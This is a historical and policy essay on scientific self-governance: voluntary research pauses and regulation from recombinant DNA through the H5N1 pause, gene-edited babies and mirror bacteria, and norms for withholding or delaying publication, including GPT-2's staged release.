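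The NIH's own position may have made it less willing to investigate the breach closely. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had warned that the same body could not properly fund and regulate this research. In March 1977 Congress was considering much tougher controls, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have helped bring them about. The NIH had a strong interest in avoiding a scandal that spring, though nothing shows that Stetten kept the matter informal for that reason.

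Cline's punishment is the best evidence that the threat to funding was real. But it is not a clean test of the recombinant DNA guidelines, because his more serious offence was breaking binding regulations that protected patients.

### Cambridge and Congress

Cities could control laboratories that the NIH could not. In the summer of 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA research and later extended it by four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* credits the campaign to Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who wanted a complete ban.

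The council gave the question to a board of citizens. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25 more, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council adopted nearly all of its recommendations into law the next month, with Vellucci voting in favour. Scientists had left local residents out of Asilomar, but after studying the evidence, the residents on the board came close to the scientists' conclusion.

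Universities still feared a patchwork of local laws, and Harvard pressed for federal standards. But Congress was considering proposals that ranged from licences for laboratories to a total moratorium until the risks had been assessed. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to come and read passages from the bills, including the heavy penalties. Two weeks later, protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum sang "We shall not be cloned". By Fredrickson's account, that ended the scientists' remaining indifference.

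Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, then led scientists and their organisations in lobbying Congress against legislation. Two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber.

Sources disagree about how many bills there were. Fredrickson counts twelve in the 95th Congress (1977–78). Cook-Deegan counts sixteen, two by March 1977 and fourteen more over "the next few years". The longer period probably explains part of the gap, since Johnson lists another major bill, S. 2234, in January 1980. The other three may have been minor bills or revised versions that only Cook-Deegan counted.

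Lobbying was only one reason the bills failed. Members of Congress disagreed about whether federal law should override local rules, and more scientists were concluding that an accidental epidemic was unlikely. The first successes in gene cloning also drew attention to its benefits. One was a San Francisco group's cloning of the insulin gene, announced in May 1977, four months before the public learned how the group had first obtained it.

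The microbiologists' campaign was probably the most effective action by any scientific society in this period. It aimed to prevent new laws restricting research, and it left the NIH guidelines as the main federal control. The society did not take on policing its members.

### Why the rules became looser

Within six months of the guidelines' release, Fredrickson thought they needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infectious disease, who knew how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12, the weakened laboratory strain, could cause an epidemic. But the guidelines had no procedure for changing them, so they barely changed for two and a half years while the NIH held meetings and hearings on a new version.

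That version took effect in January 1979. It exempted many experiments that scientists now judged harmless, lowered the containment required for others and set out a procedure for further changes. It also gave local committees more responsibility. Fourteen new members joined the advisory committee, six of them not biologists, which answered some of the complaints about scientists judging their own work.

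In January 1980 the NIH lowered the laboratory requirements for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. By then years of experiments had produced no known harm, and researchers had found that bacteria also exchange genes in nature. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the guidelines together delayed the field by two or three years at most.

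### Peers or the funder?

In April 1981 two scientists proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. One of them was David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar. A working group rejected the idea. Most of the fear had gone by February 1982, but the advisory committee, which included many scientists, still voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions that received NIH funds, though with much lighter requirements.

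Peers deserve most of the credit for raising the alarm, observing the first pause and working out the principle of containment. They also detected many of the later violations, and Cline's loss of standing among them may have hurt him more than losing one grant. Cook-Deegan adds that privately funded researchers generally followed the guidelines, which suggests that many believed in them or feared public anger. But companies also had to consider the bills in Congress, so their restraint is weak evidence for the power of professional norms.

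From 1976 onwards, the NIH was responsible for most of the rules' reach and nearly all of the formal penalties. It could also keep a rule in force after researchers were no longer afraid, which the voluntary agreements were already failing to do by the spring of that year. NIH regulation was not entirely separate from scientists' self-governance, because scientists sat on the committees that wrote the guidelines and judged the grants. But a scientific society acting alone could at most have expelled Cline, not withheld $162,283 from his research or required UCLA to account for what he had done in Israel and Italy.

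## Later pauses in biology

The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 worked in a small field and stopped for seven months, and the NIH soon made its funding conditional on following their rules. Later groups have tried to stop research with fewer of those advantages. Influenza researchers suspended some of their own experiments in 2012. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit advised against making gene-edited babies, and three years later a scientist in China announced that he had made them. Since December 2024 biologists have been trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet.

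### The bird flu pause of 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but about 60% of those with known infections have died. In 2011 two teams reported making versions that spread between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led the other. This was gain-of-function research, which here means experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. An institute of the NIH had funded both studies. The dispute began over whether journals should print the full methods and soon widened to whether anyone should do such experiments.

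On January 20, 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in a letter published in *Science* and *Nature*. They agreed not to do work likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or to experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) that Fouchier and Kawaoka promoted the idea with Paul Keim, who chaired the US government's biosecurity advisory board. They partly modelled the pause on the recombinant DNA moratorium. Fouchier admitted that those who started the pause were worried about a government move to stop the research.

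Berg and his co-signers asked for a pause in 1974 because they did not know how dangerous their experiments were. The influenza researchers, by contrast, referred to a "perceived fear" that the viruses might escape and assured the public that their laboratories were secure. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments review their rules.

The signers covered much of the field. They came from the United States, China, Japan, Britain, the Netherlands and several other places, according to *Science and Security*, a briefing from the Federation of American Scientists. (The briefing gives the number of signers as 40, the number who signed the later letter ending the pause.) The experiments were also hard to do. Robert Webster, one of the signers, later said that Fouchier and Kawaoka had spent about ten years trying to get transmissible viruses, so a rival could not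 easily have overtaken them in 60 days.

The researchers' main funder also supported the moratorium from the first day. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the heads of the NIH and its infectious disease institute promised that US agencies that conducted or funded such research would "also abide by this moratorium". The letter set no penalty, but anyone who depended on American grants had a strong reason to comply.

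### An extension, then an end by declaration

Four weeks later the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to a two-day meeting, among them Fouchier, Kawaoka, a representative of their American funder and editors from both journals. The group agreed to extend the pause but set no new end date. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that a WHO official hoped the remaining work could take "a matter of months". Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, objected to the make-up of the group. He argued that how much safety is enough depends on values, so society should decide it rather than "experts who have a horse in the race".

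The extended pause was to last until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety and security conditions for further work. By October, three of the signers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, thought that some countries had done enough. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, they called it unreasonable to wait until every country had made a final decision.

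On January 23, 2013, forty researchers declared the pause over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013). They wrote that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". Those aims were to explain the benefits of the research, to describe the safety measures, and to give governments and organisations time to review their policies. The signers could meet the first two themselves by publishing articles and speaking at meetings.

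Governments had done some of the third. The WHO had issued laboratory guidance in July 2012. Canada had decided that viruses of this kind needed laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest. In Fouchier's own country, the Netherlands, an advisory commission had concluded that the enhanced level 3 conditions in his original permit were still appropriate. The United States had not finished. On January 24 the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee recommended that two people always be present during the work and that staff avoid susceptible birds for five days afterwards, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* (2013). The panel rejected level 4, which one guest expert had warned would halt influenza research because so few such laboratories existed.

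The signers told colleagues not to restart work in countries that had not yet reached a decision, which they said included the United States and all US-funded research abroad. In *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium*, Collins and Fauci (2013) confirmed that US-funded researchers would wait until the Department of Health and Human Services had finished its framework for funding decisions. The researchers could declare the pause over, but those who relied on American money still needed the funder's agreement to resume.

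The episode is mixed evidence for self-governance. Researchers promised to stop for 60 days and stopped for a year. But the people who judged that the benefits outweighed the risks were largely those who wanted to do the experiments. By then little had changed except the paperwork, and scientists still disagreed about whether the work was worth doing.

### From a researchers' pause to government rules

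That disagreement grew in 2014, after several accidents at US federal laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, one of the agency's laboratories had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up on the NIH campus. In July, scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group asked for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly assessed the risks. Another group, Scientists for Science, replied that such research was essential and that existing laboratories could do it safely. Both groups collected signatures. Unlike the leading researchers in 1974, the scientists could not agree among themselves before speaking in public.

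In October 2014 the White House temporarily stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to pause voluntarily. Agencies could make exceptions for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. Francis Collins, the NIH director, said when the pause ended that it had at first stopped 21 projects, and that the NIH had since let ten of them proceed.

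The funding pause lasted three years. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced it with a review system, in which a panel weighed the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals before the department funded them. The department approved new projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, but the public learned of this only when *Science* reported it in February 2019. Critics complained that officials kept the reviewers' names and reasoning secret. In this respect the government process was less open than the scientists' own earlier pause, which began with a signed public letter.

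A broader policy followed in May 2024. It set rules for institutions with federal funding that conduct dual-use research of concern or work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and gave them a year to prepare. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order directed officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

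Two days later the NIH stopped accepting applications for such research. It also told grant holders, in its *Implementation Update* (2025), to check their own projects for anything the order might cover. The agency paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Critics doubted that the tuberculosis projects were the experiments people had feared, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

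### The American rules in late 2026

The replacement took more than fourteen months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date July 20, and officials released it on July 28. It bars federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or substantially risks any of seven results:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
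- disrupting a useful immune response or the protection from a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or helping it escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

A project falls under the ban only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". An agency may fund a project that might fall under the ban after an independent board has checked that it does not.

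This policy relies on researchers to judge consequences, whereas earlier ones relied on lists of pathogens. It can therefore cover dangerous viruses that aren't on a list, but its boundary is uncertain. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who helped found the Cambridge Working Group and has long wanted stricter control, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. 虎嗅网 reported that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

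The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), whose former president had led the lobbying against federal bills in 1977, also objected. It warned that the policy covers several broad categories of research, and that losing them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer wanted money for safer facilities and training instead of prohibitions, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

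The government has much better means of enforcement than the signers of 2012 had. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and the review board may audit up to a quarter of each year's negative answers. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a banned result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and up to five years of eligibility for federal life sciences funds. Their institutions can face the same penalty, which gives universities a reason to watch their own staff.

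NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, but the policy prohibits only federal funding for it. Institutions that take federal money must report banned research that others pay for, and the policy encourages but does not require them to stop it. Laboratories with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research would take a new law. The policy also does not cover purely computational work unless it involves foreign countries or institutions of concern, so a researcher may use federal money to design a dangerous organism on a computer but not to build it.

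Funding agencies had 120 days, until November 17, to tell institutions how to comply. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, the NIH's instructions were still pending and the research the agency had already flagged was still paused. The NIH has also drafted a policy on all biological hazards that would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines it first issued in 1976 (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

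Voluntary restraint now plays a small part in this system. Under the policy, for example, journals "should consider" their own review procedures for papers on potentially dangerous work, but they need not have any.

### Gene-edited babies

Editing a human embryo takes far fewer resources than influenza research, which requires secure laboratories and large grants. CRISPR, which biologists adapted for editing genes in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen place and works with equipment that many fertility clinics and university laboratories already have. The change is heritable, meaning that a child born from the edited embryo can pass it on.

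In December 2015, the US and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, chaired the organising committee. The committee's closing statement supported laboratory research on embryos but called it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use" of heritable editing until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The committee did not call this a moratorium, though it worked like one. It did not say who would decide when either condition had been met.

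He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, went ahead. He used CRISPR on embryos to alter CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. Twin girls were born in 2018. The news broke on November 25, when *MIT Technology Review* found the trial's registration documents, days before a second summit opened in Hong Kong. A third child was born the next year.

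Several American researchers had heard about He's plans in advance, and at least one had learned of the pregnancy months before the news broke, but none of them made what they knew public. No body was responsible for receiving such a warning, so a colleague who wanted to give one would have had to decide whether to tell a university, a ministry or a newspaper. At the Hong Kong summit, Baltimore called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community" and blamed a lack of transparency.

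More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed an open letter condemning He's work within about a day, but the penalties came from his employer and the state. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a Shenzhen court found that He and two collaborators had forged ethics documents, and convicted them of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. The health authorities barred him from work in reproductive medicine. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade implanting edited embryos but carried little legal force, and China made it a specific crime only in 2021.

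He Jiankui had broken the clearest international statement his field had made, and the people who wrote it could do nothing to him except say so. Some scientists concluded that the statement had been too soft. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) proposed that governments commit to a fixed period without any clinical use, after which each country could decide for itself, provided it did so openly. In May 2025 the main societies for cell and gene therapy, together with an industry alliance, called for a ten-year international moratorium.

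Prison may have deterred others in China, but it did not end interest elsewhere. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he also wanted to implant edited embryos, though Russia's health ministry called such work premature. By late 2025 at least one American start-up, Preventive, had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. The company said it would not proceed to pregnancies unless the research showed that editing could be done safely. Preventive does not depend on the federal grants that kept the influenza researchers compliant.

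### Why a pause weakens as groups multiply

A voluntary pause on something like a gene-edited baby fails the first time anyone breaks it, so its strength depends on the least restrained group. Suppose that each of *n* groups has a chance *p* of breaking the pause, and that each decides independently. The chance that one group holds is 1 − *p*, the chance that they all hold is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one breach is therefore

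1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each group has a 1% chance of defecting, the chance of a breach is about 10% with ten groups and 63% with a hundred. To keep the risk at 10% with a hundred groups, each group's chance of defecting would have to be about 0.1%. The risk also grows over time. If ten groups each have a 1% chance of defecting every year, the chance of a breach within seven years is about 50%. The 1974 pause was short and involved few groups.

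Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why the group that acts against the others' judgment need not be reckless or selfish. In one of their examples, scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV must decide whether to publish, which might help people build defences or a weapon. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, making the decision for everyone.

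Suppose several groups, all wanting to do good, can each take an action alone. Each group estimates the action's overall value, with some error, and acts if its estimate is positive. The action then happens whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive, even if the average estimate is negative and correct. As more groups make estimates, the highest one tends to rise, because there are more chances for a large overestimate.

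Suppose an experiment does more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale, and each group's error in estimating that value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single group will then wrongly judge the experiment worthwhile about 16% of the time.

| Groups able to act | Chance of at least one breach if each has a 1% chance | Chance if each has a 16% chance of misjudging |
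|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 16% |
| 10 | 10% | 82% |
| 100 | 63% | Nearly 100% |

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which groups in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own estimates suggest. These groups might pool their evidence, vote, or defer to the majority. The WHO meeting of February 2012 did something like this for the influenza researchers, although its participants were not a neutral sample of opinion.

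One objection is that research groups do not decide independently, because they read the same papers, review one another's grants and care what their colleagues think. If a hundred groups all followed one decision, the risk would stay at 1%. If they formed ten blocs, each deciding as one, it would be about 10%. The influenza researchers came close to deciding as one group, since the same small circle began, extended and ended the pause, and most of the field signed with them.

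The objection is right about the 63% figure, which is an illustration and not a forecast. But it is less reassuring about the risk itself, because influence works best on people who already belong to the community and want to stay in it. He Jiankui knew what the 2015 summit had concluded, and worked in secret. Groups can also influence one another in the wrong direction. A laboratory that believes a rival is about to break a pause has less reason to keep it, and Rebrikov's announcement came only seven months after He's. And when a whole field shares the same mistaken optimism, agreement within the field offers no protection.

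So organisers of a pause can lower each group's chance of defecting, through persuasion or penalties, or they can act while very few groups are able to defect. Campaigners against mirror bacteria hoped to do the second.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one of each pair. Proteins are built from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which interest drug companies because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

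In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be dangerous, and asked funders not to support attempts to do so. The 38 signers included Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, and a technical report of about 300 pages accompanied their article in *Science*. They argued that immune systems, which recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, might fail to notice mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them. If mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, they might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The signers thought that building such an organism was at least a decade away.

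Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the project. Her decision resembles Berg's in 1971, but it came much earlier in the technology's development. Berg's request went out when several groups were ready to start, whereas no group in 2024 was close to making a mirror bacterium. Researchers gave up little by stopping, because almost nobody was able to go ahead while others held back, and no product or career yet depended on success.

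Meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 continued the discussion. Nineteen months after the article appeared, the American policy of July 2026 listed the creation of mirror organisms among the results that federal money may not pay for. The provision appears only in two footnotes, but the five-year penalty applies to it. 虎嗅网 reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against making mirror life, and scientists remained divided over whether a ban made sense at this stage.

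One difficulty is deciding at what point research should stop. The 2024 signers did not object to mirror molecules in general. But a laboratory might build a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, to manufacture drugs cheaply. This would be useful and would also remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror cell. If many laboratories had such tools, more groups could break the pause, including some that take no American money. A rule against only the finished organism would then have to hold under much the same conditions as the 2015 statement on gene editing. It would be easier now to keep a rule against mirror ribosomes, but researchers would have to give up a real benefit to prevent a danger that is still at least one invention away.

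## Withholding or delaying publication

A pause cannot prevent an experiment that has already been done. When the influenza researchers stopped work in January 2012, *Science* and *Nature* already had two papers on their altered viruses, and people were arguing over who should be allowed to read the methods. Scientists settle such questions through publication norms, shared expectations about what to publish, withhold, delay or release only to some readers.

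### Five ways to hold back a result

| Option | What happens | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A venue turns the paper down because it is dangerous | The authors, and every other venue they might try |
| Redact | The paper appears without the details needed to repeat the work | The authors, the venue, and everyone who has seen the full version |
| Delay | The full paper appears later, for example after a software maker has repaired a flaw | The authors, the people who need time to prepare, and rivals who might publish first |
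| Release in stages | The authors put out a weaker version first and watch for misuse | The authors, and anyone else able to build the full version |
| Restrict access | Only approved readers get the sensitive part | A trusted body that checks applicants, and readers who keep the material to themselves |

A venue can refuse a paper on its own, but refusal is the easiest of the five measures to get around. The other four need the authors' help from the start. All five become harder as more people see the work, and co-authors, reviewers and the audience at a talk may have seen it before an editor notices a problem. Once people have read a method, the disclosure can't be undone, whereas a laboratory that breaks a pause can stop again.

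### Fission papers and ciphers

Physicists had tried most ways of withholding or delaying publication by 1940. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that splitting uranium atoms might lead to a bomb and that Germany might build it first. He and a few friends proposed that laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark keep sending papers to journals, to prove who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the French doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, feared losing credit and with it money for work on nuclear power, and expected private copies of the papers to reach Germany anyway. In the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth gives a simpler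 explanation, that Joliot apparently refused because of one American letter sent to a journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

Publication went on for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, and the National Research Council set one up that spring. Editors sent it any paper they had doubts about. Breit circulated papers on uranium to a small group of specialists and told the editors what the group had decided. Smyth describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful. In June the *Physical Review* still printed the discovery of neptunium, a step on the way to plutonium. But the journals did not print the finding that carbon could help sustain a chain reaction, or the calculation that a bomb needed only a modest amount of one kind of uranium.

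The committee had advantages that few later schemes could match. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. War had begun in Europe, so physicists needed little explanation of the danger, and most of them soon went into war work and had few papers to submit. They also did not lose credit permanently, because Tate sent a group of the withheld papers for publication in March 1946, according to APS News (2024).

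Cryptographers agreed to a weaker arrangement. By the late 1970s university researchers were publishing new methods of encryption, a subject that governments had largely kept to themselves, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) worried about what the papers might reveal. At its request, the American Council on Education formed a study group with members from the main computing, mathematics and engineering societies. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented, arguing that the restraints were unnecessary.

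The system's weakness became clear in 1989, when Xerox withheld a paper on fast ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Someone who had received a copy for review gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Physicists in 1940 mostly agreed that secrecy made them safer, but many cryptographers believed the opposite, because people come to trust a cipher when it survives public attempts to break it.

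### The request to redact the bird flu papers

Ron Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. That autumn the US government asked its biosecurity advisory board to examine his manuscript, submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's, submitted to *Nature*. The board unanimously advised against publishing either in full. On December 20 the Department of Health and Human Services passed the board's advice on to the authors and journals as a non-binding request.

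The board wanted the papers to report that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted them to explain the work's benefits and safety measures.

Board members gave their reasons in an article that the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council later reprinted. They judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude", because a virus this deadly might start a pandemic if it spread easily. They feared that a person, an organisation or a government could use the details to make such a virus. They still wanted the main result published so that countries could prepare, since nobody had previously known whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. They acknowledged that their recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences and compared the moment to Asilomar.

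Influenza laboratories had a reason to want the missing details, because knowing which mutations mattered would let them look for those mutations in samples from birds and people. The American government promised a secure way to share the details with people who needed them, and the editor of *Science* said the journal's cooperation would depend heavily on such a plan. So redaction could work only if someone also set up restricted access, and no system for that existed.

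### Objections and reversal

Participants at the February 2012 World Health Organization meeting that extended the research pause also read the full and redacted versions of the papers under strict security, and agreed that redaction was not viable. They saw no practical way to share the details with laboratories in many countries while keeping them confidential. Someone would have had to set the criteria for access, decide who met them and take legal responsibility for leaks. Participants also pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

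The second objection weakens the first. If any competent influenza scientist could fill the gaps, so could the scientists watching for dangerous mutations, and redaction would not have hindered them much. The second objection is still serious, because it means the cuts would mainly have stopped people without much training, who were the least able to do the experiments anyway.

Another objection was that withholding information would be unfair to the countries where H5N1 was circulating. These countries supplied virus samples to foreign laboratories under an international agreement that they should share in the benefits. If the United States had then withheld information useful to their health services, they might have become less willing to send samples.

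On March 29 and 30 the American board met again in closed session and considered revised manuscripts, unpublished data and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's once he had made some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought the revised papers did not show how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. They had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. The minority thought the altered viruses in Fouchier's paper appeared to be as harmful as the original strain, and that the data were "immediately and directly enabling" for anyone who wanted to misuse them. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Eighteen experts with the same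 manuscript, data and briefing could not agree on what an attacker could learn from the paper. This is discouraging for any conference that hopes to settle such questions in a few weeks with volunteers.

Francis Collins and the health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript abroad. This requirement was the only legally binding control applied in the affair. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

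The board's request delayed the papers by about five or six months but removed nothing that it had first wanted to keep secret. The journals cooperated by holding both papers while the arguments went on. The plan failed because nobody could run the system of restricted access it depended on, and the board asked the government to build one for future cases. Its members also repeated an older warning that dual-use problems should be identified early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready to print. A US policy released during their March meeting moved toward this by telling agencies to look for seven types of experiment on fifteen pathogens and toxins among the projects they funded. If other precautions were not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, have the work classified or end the funding.

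### How often journals stop a paper

Journals had been screening for potentially harmful papers for years. After the anthrax letters of 2001, editors of journals including *Science*, *Nature* and those of the American Society for Microbiology began to work out a common approach. In 2003 they announced that they would change or decline a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society.

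Journals have almost never had to decline a paper on security grounds. In 2002 the microbiology society received almost 14,000 manuscripts, identified about 300 on especially dangerous agents, and sent two of those for further review. The Nature journals flagged 28 of about 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them on security grounds. Most journals did not screen for such risks. Resnik, Barner and Dinse (2011) surveyed 155 journals for *Dual-Use Review Policies of Biomedical Research Journals* and found that about 8% had a written policy on dual-use research and about 6% had dealt with any such research in the previous five years.

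The small number of rejections could mean that dangerous papers are rare, that editors miss them, or that authors hold them back or tone them down before submitting. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out papers that editors accepted after asking for changes. With the bird flu papers, at least, the authors, the journals and their reviewers all recognised the problem before publication.

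Redaction has worked in a simpler case. In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. They left out the gene sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against the toxin. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin did work, and the sequence was released. Redaction was simpler here because very few people had the sequence, the journal agreed to omit it, and everyone knew that an effective antitoxin would make secrecy unnecessary. Of these conditions, the bird flu case had only the journal's agreement.

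### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried a staged release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that continued a piece of text in fluent English. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers set during training, but withheld the full version with 1.5 billion. Over the following months it gave some outside researchers access to study the risks, and it released two intermediate sizes in May and August. It released the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

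Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, released their own model of the same size in August, before OpenAI's November release. They estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI's schedule therefore delayed people with modest funds and the right skills by about six months.

It is unclear whether the staged release prevented any harm. Little misuse appeared, which might mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Far stronger text generators are now in everyday use, so the case matters mainly as a precedent. No conference played a part in the decision. OpenAI put the paper on its own website, so no venue could have blocked publication by rejecting it.

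### When publishing helps defenders

Critics of OpenAI's caution argued that openness makes everyone safer. They borrowed the argument from computer security, where publishing a flaw can let defenders repair it on millions of machines within days.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers cannot assume the same result. Publication helps attackers less if they already have the knowledge, would soon find it themselves, or lack the skill to apply it. It helps defenders more if it draws extra people into the search for a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to spread.

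Software flaws often do well on the last two points. But suppose a paper describes a cheap way to imitate anyone's voice over the telephone. A fraudster can use the method at once, while defenders would have to change how banks check identity and how families respond to a frightening call. Vulnerabilities in people or institutions take far longer to fix than those in programs, so publishing such a method is more likely to favour attackers.

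This way of thinking helps reviewers identify what they need to find out, though it does not settle a venue's decision. The bird flu board split over these questions, namely how much the paper would help an attacker and how soon surveillance laboratories could use it. Machine learning reviewers would usually have to judge with less evidence and without a classified briefing.

Withholding a method that attackers already know also does harm, because it mainly keeps the method from defenders. This risk grows as more groups work on the same problem, since several laboratories may already have found what an editor holds back.

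### Access for vetted readers

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Microsoft researchers and colleagues on AI protein design and biosecurity, and accepted that some of the data and software would be available only on application. This kind of arrangement had been missing in 2012. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the restricted material, sorts it into tiers by hazard, and checks who applicants are, where they work and what they want it for. Approved users sign an agreement on how they will use the material, and an endowment pays to keep the system running.

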